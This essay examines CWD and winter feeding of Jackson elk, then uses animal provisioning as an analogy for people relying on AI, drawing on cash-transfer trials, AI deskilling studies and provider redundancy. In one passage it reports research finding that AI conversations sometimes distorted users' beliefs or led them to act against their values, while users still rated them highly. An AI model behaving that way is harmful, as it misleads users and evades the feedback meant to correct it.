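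The arrangement looked like a success for most of that time, until chronic wasting disease (CWD) arrived. CWD is a fatal, untreatable disease of the nervous system in deer, elk and moose, caused by misfolded proteins called prions. Elk catch it from one another and from soil and plants that infected animals have contaminated, where prions stay infectious for years. According to the *2026 National Elk Refuge CWD Response Strategy Update* (Girard, 2026), an animal's health does not affect whether it catches the disease.

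This removes most of the ways feeding could help. In the model, good food cannot lower δ, and γ is zero because no animal recovers. Feeding can still increase contact and keep infected elk alive longer, and both raise R0. The model leaves out the contaminated ground, which elk at a feeding site return to day after day. An infected elk takes about 16 months to look ill and probably sheds prions for most of that time, so staff cannot keep the disease out by removing elk that look sick.

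Elk densities on the refuge have reached 1,089 per square kilometre, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Predictions of Elk and Chronic Wasting Disease Dynamics* (2025), and elk meet two to four times as often when people feed them in winter. In one captive herd with an average density of 32 elk per square kilometre, more than 37% had the disease. Captive elk stay together all year, though, while elk on the refuge crowd together only in winter.

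In December 2020, hunters killed the first elk in the Jackson herd known to have chronic wasting disease. In the winter and spring of 2025, biologists found the disease at four of the feedgrounds Wyoming runs nearby. The worst outbreak was at Dell Creek, where six carcasses tested positive. An infected elk with Dell Creek ear tags was later found dead at Black Butte. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *CWD detected in new feedground* reports a fifth infected site, Muddy Creek, among the 21 the state operates.

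The refuge found its first cases in spring 2026. On April 15 staff killed an emaciated cow that kept apart from the others and could not coordinate her movements, and on April 20 they found another cow dead. Both tested positive. The refuge had not provided feed that winter, so the cows cannot have caught the disease at a refuge feedline in the preceding months. Given the 16-month delay, the first cow was more likely infected around the winter of 2024–25, but nobody knows where.

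### Simulating the next twenty years

Fewer than 1% of the Jackson herd has the disease, so the argument that feeding will do serious harm depends on forecasts. Researchers at the U.S. Geological Survey built a computer model that tracks elk each month by age, sex, winter location and infection. They assumed that one winter in four would be severe and would kill extra elk wherever people did not feed them. They simulated each policy 100 times.

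After 20 years of continued feeding, a projected average of 6,700 elk would remain in the study area, which covers the Jackson herd and part of a neighbouring one, compared with 8,400 if the refuge stopped feeding at once. The Jackson herd alone would shrink considerably either way, to an average of 5,200 elk with continued feeding, 35% of them infected, or 6,700 without it, 24% of them infected.

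Without feeding, elk populations were smaller for the first 5 to 10 years. They became larger than fed populations between years 7 and 13, once more than a fifth of the fed herd was infected. To isolate the effect of ending feeding, the researchers also ran the model without disease. The number of elk wintering on the refuge then fell by 38% if hunting continued at the same rate, or by 14% if hunters killed fewer cows as the herd declined. The early loss was smaller when the model included disease. In the wider area, deaths from disease and natural causes over the first five winters averaged 8,100 without feeding and 8,000 with it, presumably because fewer infections made up for harder winters.

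The early loss comes mainly from keeping more elk than the winter range can support, and the later loss from disease. Neither requires the elk to have forgotten how to graze, and a panel of experts thought that about half of the refuge's elk would keep wintering there without feed.

The forecast is uncertain. Its transmission rates come from expert estimates rather than field measurements. Every 100 simulated cows also raised about 40 calves, compared with 22 in the real Jackson herd. In 30% of the runs, stopping did not leave more elk at year 20. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the state's feedgrounds would stay open and that about a third of the refuge's elk would move to them. That partly explains why infection reaches 24% even when the refuge stops feeding, so the simulation does not show what would happen if all feeding ended.

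The low rate of infection among the elk of Laramie Peak, in southeastern Wyoming, is a fair objection to forecasts this high, but it is weak evidence about elk crowded together on feedgrounds. By Girard's figures, only 4.3% of the Laramie Peak elk had the disease on average between 2020 and 2024. Koshmrl (2026), in *Wyoming analysis debunks common argument for feeding elk regardless of deadly CWD*, reports that free-ranging elk in the Laramie Mountains have 327 times as much room in winter as elk on feedgrounds.

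### The 7% threshold

In 2025 the refuge and its partner agencies considered a compromise. Staff would keep feeding the elk for ten years while hunters reduced the number on the refuge to 5,000, but would stop early if 7% of the Jackson herd became infected. The 7% threshold came from earlier research predicting that the herd would shrink at that level of infection even without hunting.

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Predictions of Elk, Chronic Wasting Disease Dynamics, and Socioeconomics Under Alternative D* (2025) compares versions of this plan with and without the threshold and the extra hunting. These are the averages for the Jackson herd at year 20:

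| Policy | Elk | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Stop feeding at once | 6,724 | 24% |
| Stop at 7% infected, or after ten years | 6,452 | 23% |
| The same, with more hunting | 6,143 | 26% |
| Feed for all 20 years | 5,166 | 35% |
| Stop after ten years, with more hunting | 4,754 | 28% |
| Stop after ten years | 4,421 | 25% |

Surprisingly, the bottom rows show that feeding for ten years and then stopping, whatever the level of disease, leaves fewer elk at year 20 than either stopping now or never stopping. By year 10 about 38% of the herd is infected, and the survivors then lose their winter food as well. The threshold is valuable because it makes the refuge act before the disease has spread that far. Infection was falling again by year 20, so a late stop might look better over a longer period.

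The refuge's latest proposal does not include it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Elk Refuge Draft, Updated Bison and Elk Management Plan* (August 28, 2026) proposes to reduce the number of elk on the refuge to about 5,000 over ten years, mostly through hunting, and to decide each year with partner agencies whether to continue feeding. The Service defends the yearly decision as the most flexible choice while the science of the disease is still developing. It also considered three alternatives: feeding indefinitely; stopping within seven years or as soon as 3% of the herd is infected; and cutting rations immediately and ending all feeding after five years. The Service may still change the draft or choose another plan.

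According to the Service's analysis, the herd should do about as well as under the 3% rule if feeding ends at 3–7% infection, but the result approaches that of feeding indefinitely if it goes on much longer. Koshmrl (2026), in *National Elk Refuge plan calls for feeding Jackson Hole elk*, points out that the proposal doesn't require the refuge to stop feeding.

### Why the feeding is hard to end

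There is some reason to doubt that letting managers decide each year will be enough. The refuge's 2007 plan also aimed for 5,000 elk, and managers never reached that number. From 2019 they shortened the feeding season, but the number of elk relying on the feed did not fall.

People around the refuge have good reasons to want the elk to be fed. In the simulations, elk spent a combined 13.8 million days on private land over 20 years if feeding stopped at once, compared with 12.4 million if it continued. Ranchers fear brucellosis, a bacterial disease that elk can pass to cattle. Feeding helps the disease spread among elk but also keeps them away from the cattle. Paul Cross, who led the simulations, told the news site WyoFile that without feeding there would be more complaints and "more elk running around with volleyball nets on their head."

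Hunting businesses would also lose income if feeding stopped. In the simulation, outfitters earned an average of $12.6 million over 20 years with feeding and $10.9 million without it, even though stopping feeding left more elk at the end. Safari Club International (2026), a hunters' organisation, wants feeding to continue until the elk have enough other winter habitat. That condition is reasonable because lost habitat was the original problem, but it could delay the end of feeding indefinitely. The state's own feedgrounds are no easier to close, because Wyoming's plan for them requires consensus with groups such as ranchers and outfitters, who have traditionally supported feeding.

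Feeding elk keeps them from going hungry and keeps them out of people's hay. Those benefits come every winter, while the harm builds up over a decade or more and can outlast the feeding because prions stay in the ground. The harm may also reach beyond the elk. *National Elk Refuge fields questions about what feeding elk could mean* (Huntington, 2026) describes a new study suggesting that prions may pass through soil into streams or groundwater, though nobody has documented the disease in a person.

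Waiting also weakens the case for ending feeding. A manager who stops while infection is rare accepts a few worse winters in exchange for a larger herd later. If the manager waits until a third of the herd is infected, the simulations suggest that stopping will leave fewer elk than continuing to feed for at least the next ten years. There will then be a humane argument for feeding them again.

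## How far the comparison carries from animals to people

An argument from analogy takes two cases that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of the first is plausibly true of the second. Here the first case is a fed animal and the second is a person supplied by an AI. Both get something they need from a source they do not control. Pensioners do too, but they do not behave much like bears that feed at a dump, so this similarity alone is not enough to support the analogy.

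Counting likenesses is therefore a poor way to judge the argument. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

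Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The two cases must have observable similarities, and those similarities must be causally connected to the outcome in the first case. The comparison also fails if something essential to that causal connection is known to be missing from the second case. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

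Paul Bartha's later account keeps the central idea but does not require a known cause. It requires a clear connection in the first case between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the second case. This allows arguments like Benjamin Franklin's. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways, though he knew of no cause linking those twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal. Biologists know a fair amount about why feeding harms animals, so the comparison with AI can be held to the stricter test of a known cause.

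| What happened to the animals | Cause | Would AI provisioning share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies entered campgrounds after the dumps closed, and people killed them | They had learned to look for food among people | Partly. People might turn to whoever still had supplies, but they could plan and warn one another |
| Captive-born carnivores often starved after release | They grew up without practising | Yes, if children grow up with AI doing the tasks |
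| Adults might forget how to forage (the chickadee test found no sign of it) | Disuse | Possibly. An AI can take over a whole task, while the chickadees still found most of their own food |
| Hatchery steelhead left fewer offspring in the river | Staff chose the parents, and weak fish survived | No, except perhaps over many generations |
| Infections spread at some feeding sites | Animals gathered in one place | Not literally, but one fault could affect everyone who used the same system |
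| Elk outnumbered what their winter range could support | Feed kept more of them alive | Possibly, if a population came to need more than it could produce without AI |
| Dolphin calves died while their mothers waited for fish | Waiting took time from care | Not if the supply takes no waiting |

Disuse and growing up without practice are the mechanisms that apply most directly to people, but they have the weakest evidence among free-living animals. Disease at feeding sites has much better evidence, but applies to people only as a metaphor for shared failures. The animal cases are a good reason to investigate what AI provisioning might do to people, but they do not make any particular harm likely.

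### What people can do that animals cannot

People can foresee a shortage and prepare for it by storing food, keeping an old generator working and writing down how the water plant runs. This weakens the fourth premise, that people would lose agency, resilience or bargaining power, but mainly the part about resilience. Preparing takes resources every year and is useful only if the supply fails, so people may put it off even when they see the danger. Written instructions also help only people who still know enough to follow them.

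People can also tell a provider that its help is doing harm and ask for something else, such as lessons instead of finished work, whereas an elk cannot ask for its alfalfa to be spread over a wider area. This difference weakens the third premise, that AI provisioning would share the relevant features of feeding animals, but only if people notice the harm and the provider acts on what they say.

People can also organise, for example by forming a cooperative, setting up a second supplier or voting out officials who distribute an income badly. This is another reason to doubt the fourth premise, but organising protects people's resilience more than their bargaining power, because an organised group still needs to have something the other side would miss in order to bargain.

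People can also be given money, which they can spend on almost anything for sale, whereas an animal can only eat what it gets. In Malawi, the charity GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, reports that people in one village bought sewing machines, goats and the area's first refrigerator, and that someone opened a makeshift cinema charging 12 cents a ticket. Knight was writing for a network that promotes basic income, and a list of purchases does not show what the village would have done without the money. The third premise is therefore weaker when a provider hands out cash than when it hands out meals or completed work. The difference would shrink if one AI system made everything for sale.

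Finally, a capable provider could correct the side effects of its care. The kākāpō team adjusted its feeding after finding that too many of the chicks were male, and an AI might similarly notice that people were losing a skill and start teaching it. This weakens the step from the third premise to the fourth. Such correction works less well for lost bargaining power, because people who rely on the provider to correct the effects of their dependence then depend on it for one more thing.

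None of these differences affects the first two premises, which are about animals, or the fifth, which is a judgement about what matters.

### Whether people stop working

Governments and charities have long given people money and food, so we don't have to rely on the comparison with animals alone. If being given these things were enough to make people passive, we would expect many recipients to stop working.

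The most thorough American test is a trial that the research organisation OpenResearch ran in parts of Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900, so the larger payment raised income by about 40%. The researchers combined surveys with official earnings records and time diaries on a phone app, and 96% of participants answered the final survey.

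*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found a moderate reduction in work. Recipients' labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar of transfer, the household earned about 28 cents less. Most of the time gained went to leisure.

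People who work an hour less because they can afford to are exercising agency, so the drop in hours is poor evidence that the money made them less capable. Some other results are less encouraging. The fall in earnings grew over the three years, and recipients did not find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear increase in the number who did. Wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. Recipients also saved little of the money on balance, even though the payments had a fixed end. That counts against the reply that people will use their foresight to prepare, although someone on a low income may have more urgent uses for $1,000 than saving it.

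Later work from the same trial does not suggest that recipients stopped valuing work or neglected their families. The researchers' page *New Research* reports some evidence that recipients saw work as more important than the control group did. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the larger payment spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely, roughly the opposite of what happened to the dolphins.

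Results from smaller American trials vary widely. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomised trials that reported employment. The average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and in the trials that recorded dropout, an average of 37% of participants left. The four largest trials, including OpenResearch's, are more reliable, and their average effect was −3.2 points. Most of the evidence therefore suggests a small or moderate withdrawal from work, and all of it comes from the pandemic or its aftermath.

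Alaska offers a longer test, because the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. With so few unpaid Alaskans to serve as a comparison group, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people employed. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, which could mean that full-time workers cut their hours or that people without jobs took part-time ones.

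Jones and Marinescu think two effects roughly cancelled out. A study of lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend the dividend, so local businesses hire more people, which other research suggests should raise employment by about one point. The expected net effect is a fall of 0.7 points, while their main estimate was a rise of 0.1. The economists Feinberg and Kuehn found that the dividend reduced work, but their method largely compares Alaskans with one another, so it misses any boost to the state's whole economy.

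Food aid is closer to what people give animals, because the recipients get the food itself. In *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?*, Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005) used evidence from sub-Saharan Africa to test critics' long-standing worry that food aid discourages farming and other work. The apparent effect disappeared once they accounted for other factors linked to both aid and production. Aid tends to go where people are already struggling, so in a simple comparison the hardship that prompted the aid can look like a result of it. Someone who saw hungry animals at a feeder would make the same mistake by concluding that the feeder had weakened them.

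### A twelve-year promise in Kenya

OpenResearch's recipients knew they would need their wages again within three years. GiveDirectly's trial in rural Kenya comes closer to a permanent supply. It randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | About $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500, paid within two months |
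| 100 | Nothing |

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after nearly two years, the villages with the 12-year promise had 25% more businesses outside farming than the unpaid villages, and these businesses' revenues after costs had nearly doubled. Households worked about as many hours in total as those in the unpaid villages, but spent fewer of them on other people's farms and more on their own businesses. They were also more satisfied with life and much less likely to report depression.

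The comparison between the first two groups is especially useful because adults in both had received about the same amount of money by the time of the survey, but only one group expected another ten years of it. That group's villages had more businesses and higher revenues, the opposite of what we would expect if a guaranteed income made people complacent. However, the differences between the two groups were only borderline significant.

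Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A household that saves cash loses some of it because it has nowhere safe to put it. In their illustration, each dollar saved becomes 90 cents by the next period. If the household first pays a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up a shop, each further dollar it invests becomes $1.20. But the fixed cost is larger than its starting wealth and one period's income combined, and it cannot borrow, so it must save hard, at a loss, to reach that sum. A household with two years of payments may reach it just as the payments end, while one with 12 years of payments will have much more to invest afterwards. Consistent with this, people promised payments for longer were far more likely to join savings clubs, in which members pool their money and take turns receiving the pot.

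A large sum at the start removes the need to save up. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that recipients of the single payment did best, opening more businesses even than people promised payments for 12 years. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance, however, and mental health improved less among people paid all at once.

These results call for some caution because two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly and the results cover only the first two of the 12 years. But the broader evidence is consistent with them. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that cash made people more likely to work and raised their incomes, school enrolment and psychological wellbeing.

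The strongest reply to the worry about provisioning is that poverty itself limits agency. Before the Kenyan trial, 85% of the households surveyed had gone hungry at least once in the past year. Someone who wants to run a shop and knows how still can't do it without money for stock. The trial also paid each adult separately, so a woman who left her partner could take her remaining payments with her. Steady support lets people in that position do more. The effect of provisioning may therefore depend on how much people already have, much as feeding is thought to help hungry macaques and harm well-fed ones.

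### What happens when the money stops

Whether people keep working while they receive payments is evidence about reliance. To test for dependence, researchers have to compare former recipients with people who never received payments, as the chickadee experiment did with fed and unfed birds. They can do this using cash programmes that have ended.

Crosta and colleagues found that the gains from these completed programmes largely lasted. More than two years after the first payment, the benefit to household spending had shrunk modestly, while the benefit to assets had held steady. Former recipients were still better off than people who had received nothing, which is the opposite of what dependence would produce. In Kenya, too, households had put about a fifth to two-fifths of the money into savings, livestock, business equipment and other assets that would remain if the payments ended.

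Children are a harder case, since being provided for might stop them from learning to manage on their own. *The long-term impact of (un)conditional cash transfers on labour market outcomes* (2023) found that a cash grant in Ecuador had no overall long-run effect on work. An earlier study it cites looked at children whose families had qualified for the grant in 2002–03. About ten years later, they were roughly as likely as others to have a job, and some estimates for women were slightly higher. The 2023 result applies only to families near the income limit, so the poorest children may have fared differently.

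These findings are strong evidence against the idea that supplying people with necessities is enough to make them helpless. But few of the studies that Crosta and colleagues collected followed anyone for more than four years. The families also kept working, farming or otherwise looking after themselves while the payments lasted.

### What the trials left in place

An AI could supply far more than any of these programmes did. Alaska's dividend was only $2,072 a person in 2015, one of its more generous years, and most American trials lasted less than two years. People may respond differently when they never expect to need a wage again. Corinth and Mayhew cite research on American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income. Individual recipients in the OpenResearch trial earned about 16 cents less. The gap may be partly because lottery players are not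 typical of people on low incomes. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) found signs of a similar pattern within a single experiment, in which moderate grants led people to work more and the largest ones seemed to discourage work. Crosta and colleagues found that the benefits of cash rose roughly in proportion to the amount, but only within the range that programmes had tried, which is far less than it would take to support someone fully for life.

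People outside the trials also kept working. When Kenyan recipients left farm jobs to run their own businesses, workers from outside the village apparently replaced them. A recipient in Dallas who stopped driving a truck could still buy groceries that someone else had delivered. Skills could therefore lapse in one household without disappearing from society, and people outside the programme could help if a payment failed.

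Some of the best results also depended on demand for human labour. Alaska's dividend probably supported employment because residents spent it at businesses that needed staff. Kenyan shops did well because their neighbours had money to spend there. If AI could run the shops and make the goods for less than people could, the same spending might create very few jobs. Recipients who wanted to go back to work might then find that nobody was hiring, however well they had kept up their skills.

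The trials provide the least evidence about bargaining power, because employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Alaska's government, with its oil money, needed them less than most. Even if nobody in the trials worked less, we still would not know how a government would treat citizens whose work and taxes it did not need.

Cash also left recipients to make their own decisions. A woman in Kenya who received $0.75 a day still had to decide whether to open a shop, what to stock and which neighbours to trust with credit. An AI assistant could make those decisions for her and then run the shop, so evidence about cash payments cannot show whether she would still know how to run it herself.

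## Human skills and fallback capacity when AI does the work

Researchers can test what people are still able to do by themselves by taking away an AI tool that has been doing part of their work. Most of these studies cover doctors, students and programmers, over periods from about an hour to three years.

As with fed animals, people might lose a skill through lack of practice, or the young might never learn it. People who can still do the job may also stop checking the AI's work closely and miss mistakes they would once have caught. Their attention may recover within days, but a generation that never learned the skill would need years to catch up.

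Much of this loss is harmless. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and they are no worse off. A lost skill matters if people need it to notice when the provider is wrong, or to manage without the provider. An accountant who can no longer add long columns in her head has lost very little, but if she can't tell when the software has counted a payment twice, her firm has lost its check on the software. Only some people need to keep such a skill, provided there are enough of them to take over in time and teach others.

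### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can highlight anything suspicious in the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that adopted such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

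In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

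Lapsed attention seems more likely than lost knowledge, because three months is a short time for such doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was also looking for polyps.

The clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which made room for more patients from the waiting list, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Even examinations done with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier. That difference could be chance, but it is hard to explain by lost skill alone, since the doctors had AI assistance.

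A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, that final rate was no better or worse than the starting rate.

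The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI enough to lose skill, since it did not measurably help them.

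A longer, three-year study by Okumura and colleagues did not show a decline either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that detection without AI held steady among weaker doctors and improved among stronger ones. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

AI may even help train better doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent almost a minute longer looking per examination, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had made them more thorough. But each group had only three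 doctors, so the AI-trained group may just have been more talented.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That justifies watching for the problem but doesn't show that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learning with an AI that knows the answer

The evidence is stronger for beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AI help in high-school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

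During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as it. The GPT Base result is dependence in the strict sense, and the chickadees that lost their feeder showed no sign of this.

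Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time and that students copied its errors. Newer models make far fewer mistakes at this level, but a student who copies a correct answer still gets no practice. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their marks in practice but learned no more than those with a textbook.

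Other experiments have found learning gains from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks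 and had to fix them alone.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
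| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored far higher on the quiz. But the groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have learned more because they were already better at learning. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later.

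Other studies also have the problem that participants chose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who had asked did worse at the end, but some of them may have asked because they were already struggling.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. One possible explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more effectively. If so, exams without AI might protect skills by giving people a reason to maintain them, but the study found only a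 correlation.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how far this extends. Experiments measure what people can do unaided, but only in small groups, and AI companies can observe millions of users but see only the work they do with the AI. There is not yet evidence that AI is eroding learning across whole societies, and the usual data would not reveal it if it were.

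### Losing the ability to check

A programmer who can no longer write a certain kind of code may still be able to judge whether the AI has written it properly. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are worrying because the quiz tested the skills people need to supervise an AI (reading code, understanding it and finding errors) and not the ability to write code.

Checking also helps people keep those skills. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional software developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker understanding of it. Seniority did not reliably protect against this. Teams with shared coding conventions had another way to understand the code, so a team's ability to check can come partly from how it organises its work.

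People can also let an AI make personal judgements for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

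A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For value judgements, "tell me if I'm a good person" would be rated moderate, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" would be rated severe. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

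Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and regretting it.

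In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted against their own values gave lower ratings and often said they regretted what they had done. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A provider that learns from users' approval may therefore get little warning that it is doing harm.

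Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered, because they didn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. That seems right as long as the GPS works. But their definition of disempowerment is based on how things turn out for a person now, so someone who always gets excellent advice from an AI could count as fully empowered and still be helpless without it.

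The researchers recorded reliance separately. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. As with food aid, it is hard to tell cause from effect. Single conversations cannot show whether the AI had displaced friends and family or whether people turned to it because they had nobody else.

### One provider or several

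A society can survive most of its members losing a skill if some people still have it or another supplier can take over. But a second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails.

Suppose a country relies on AI for medical advice, payroll and freight, and each AI provider is down on 1% of days (an invented figure). If everyone uses the same provider, the whole country loses all three services on three or four days a year. If there are three providers and they fail independently, all three are down on the same day one day in a million, or about once every 2,700 years.

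Now suppose that all three use the same network company, which fails on 0.2% of days and takes them all down. If c is the chance of that shared failure, p the chance that a provider fails for its own reasons, and n the number of providers, the chance that all of them are down is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With c at 0.2%, p must be about 0.8% for each provider to be down on 1% of days overall. The table shows the results.

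| Invented example | Time each person is without AI per year | Days on which everyone is without it |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 3.65 days | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent providers, no switching | 3.65 days | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three independent providers, easy switching | About 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three providers with a shared network, easy switching | About 17.5 hours | 1 in 500 |

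If people can't switch providers, having three instead of one doesn't lower the average person's risk of losing service, but it means that two-thirds of the country can usually help the rest. Being able to switch greatly reduces that risk, unless the providers share a weak point. Ten providers on the same network would be hardly better than three, because a failure of the network accounts for almost all the risk. Switching also requires spare capacity. When one of three equal providers fails, each of the others has to serve 50% more customers and may fail under the load.

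Something close to the shared-network case happened on November 18, 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare cut off many of its customers, including both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Someone who kept one assistant as a backup for the other could have lost both. According to Cloudflare, an automatically generated file had grown too large for its software to handle. Its engineers first suspected an attack, then found the file and replaced it with an older version, and most traffic was restored after about three hours. The repair depended on people who understood the system well enough to realise that their first guess was wrong.

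AIs from different providers can also make the same mistakes, and these may go unnoticed, whereas everyone notices an outage. Suppose a clinic has a second AI check the first, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second AI is wrong in half of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as many.

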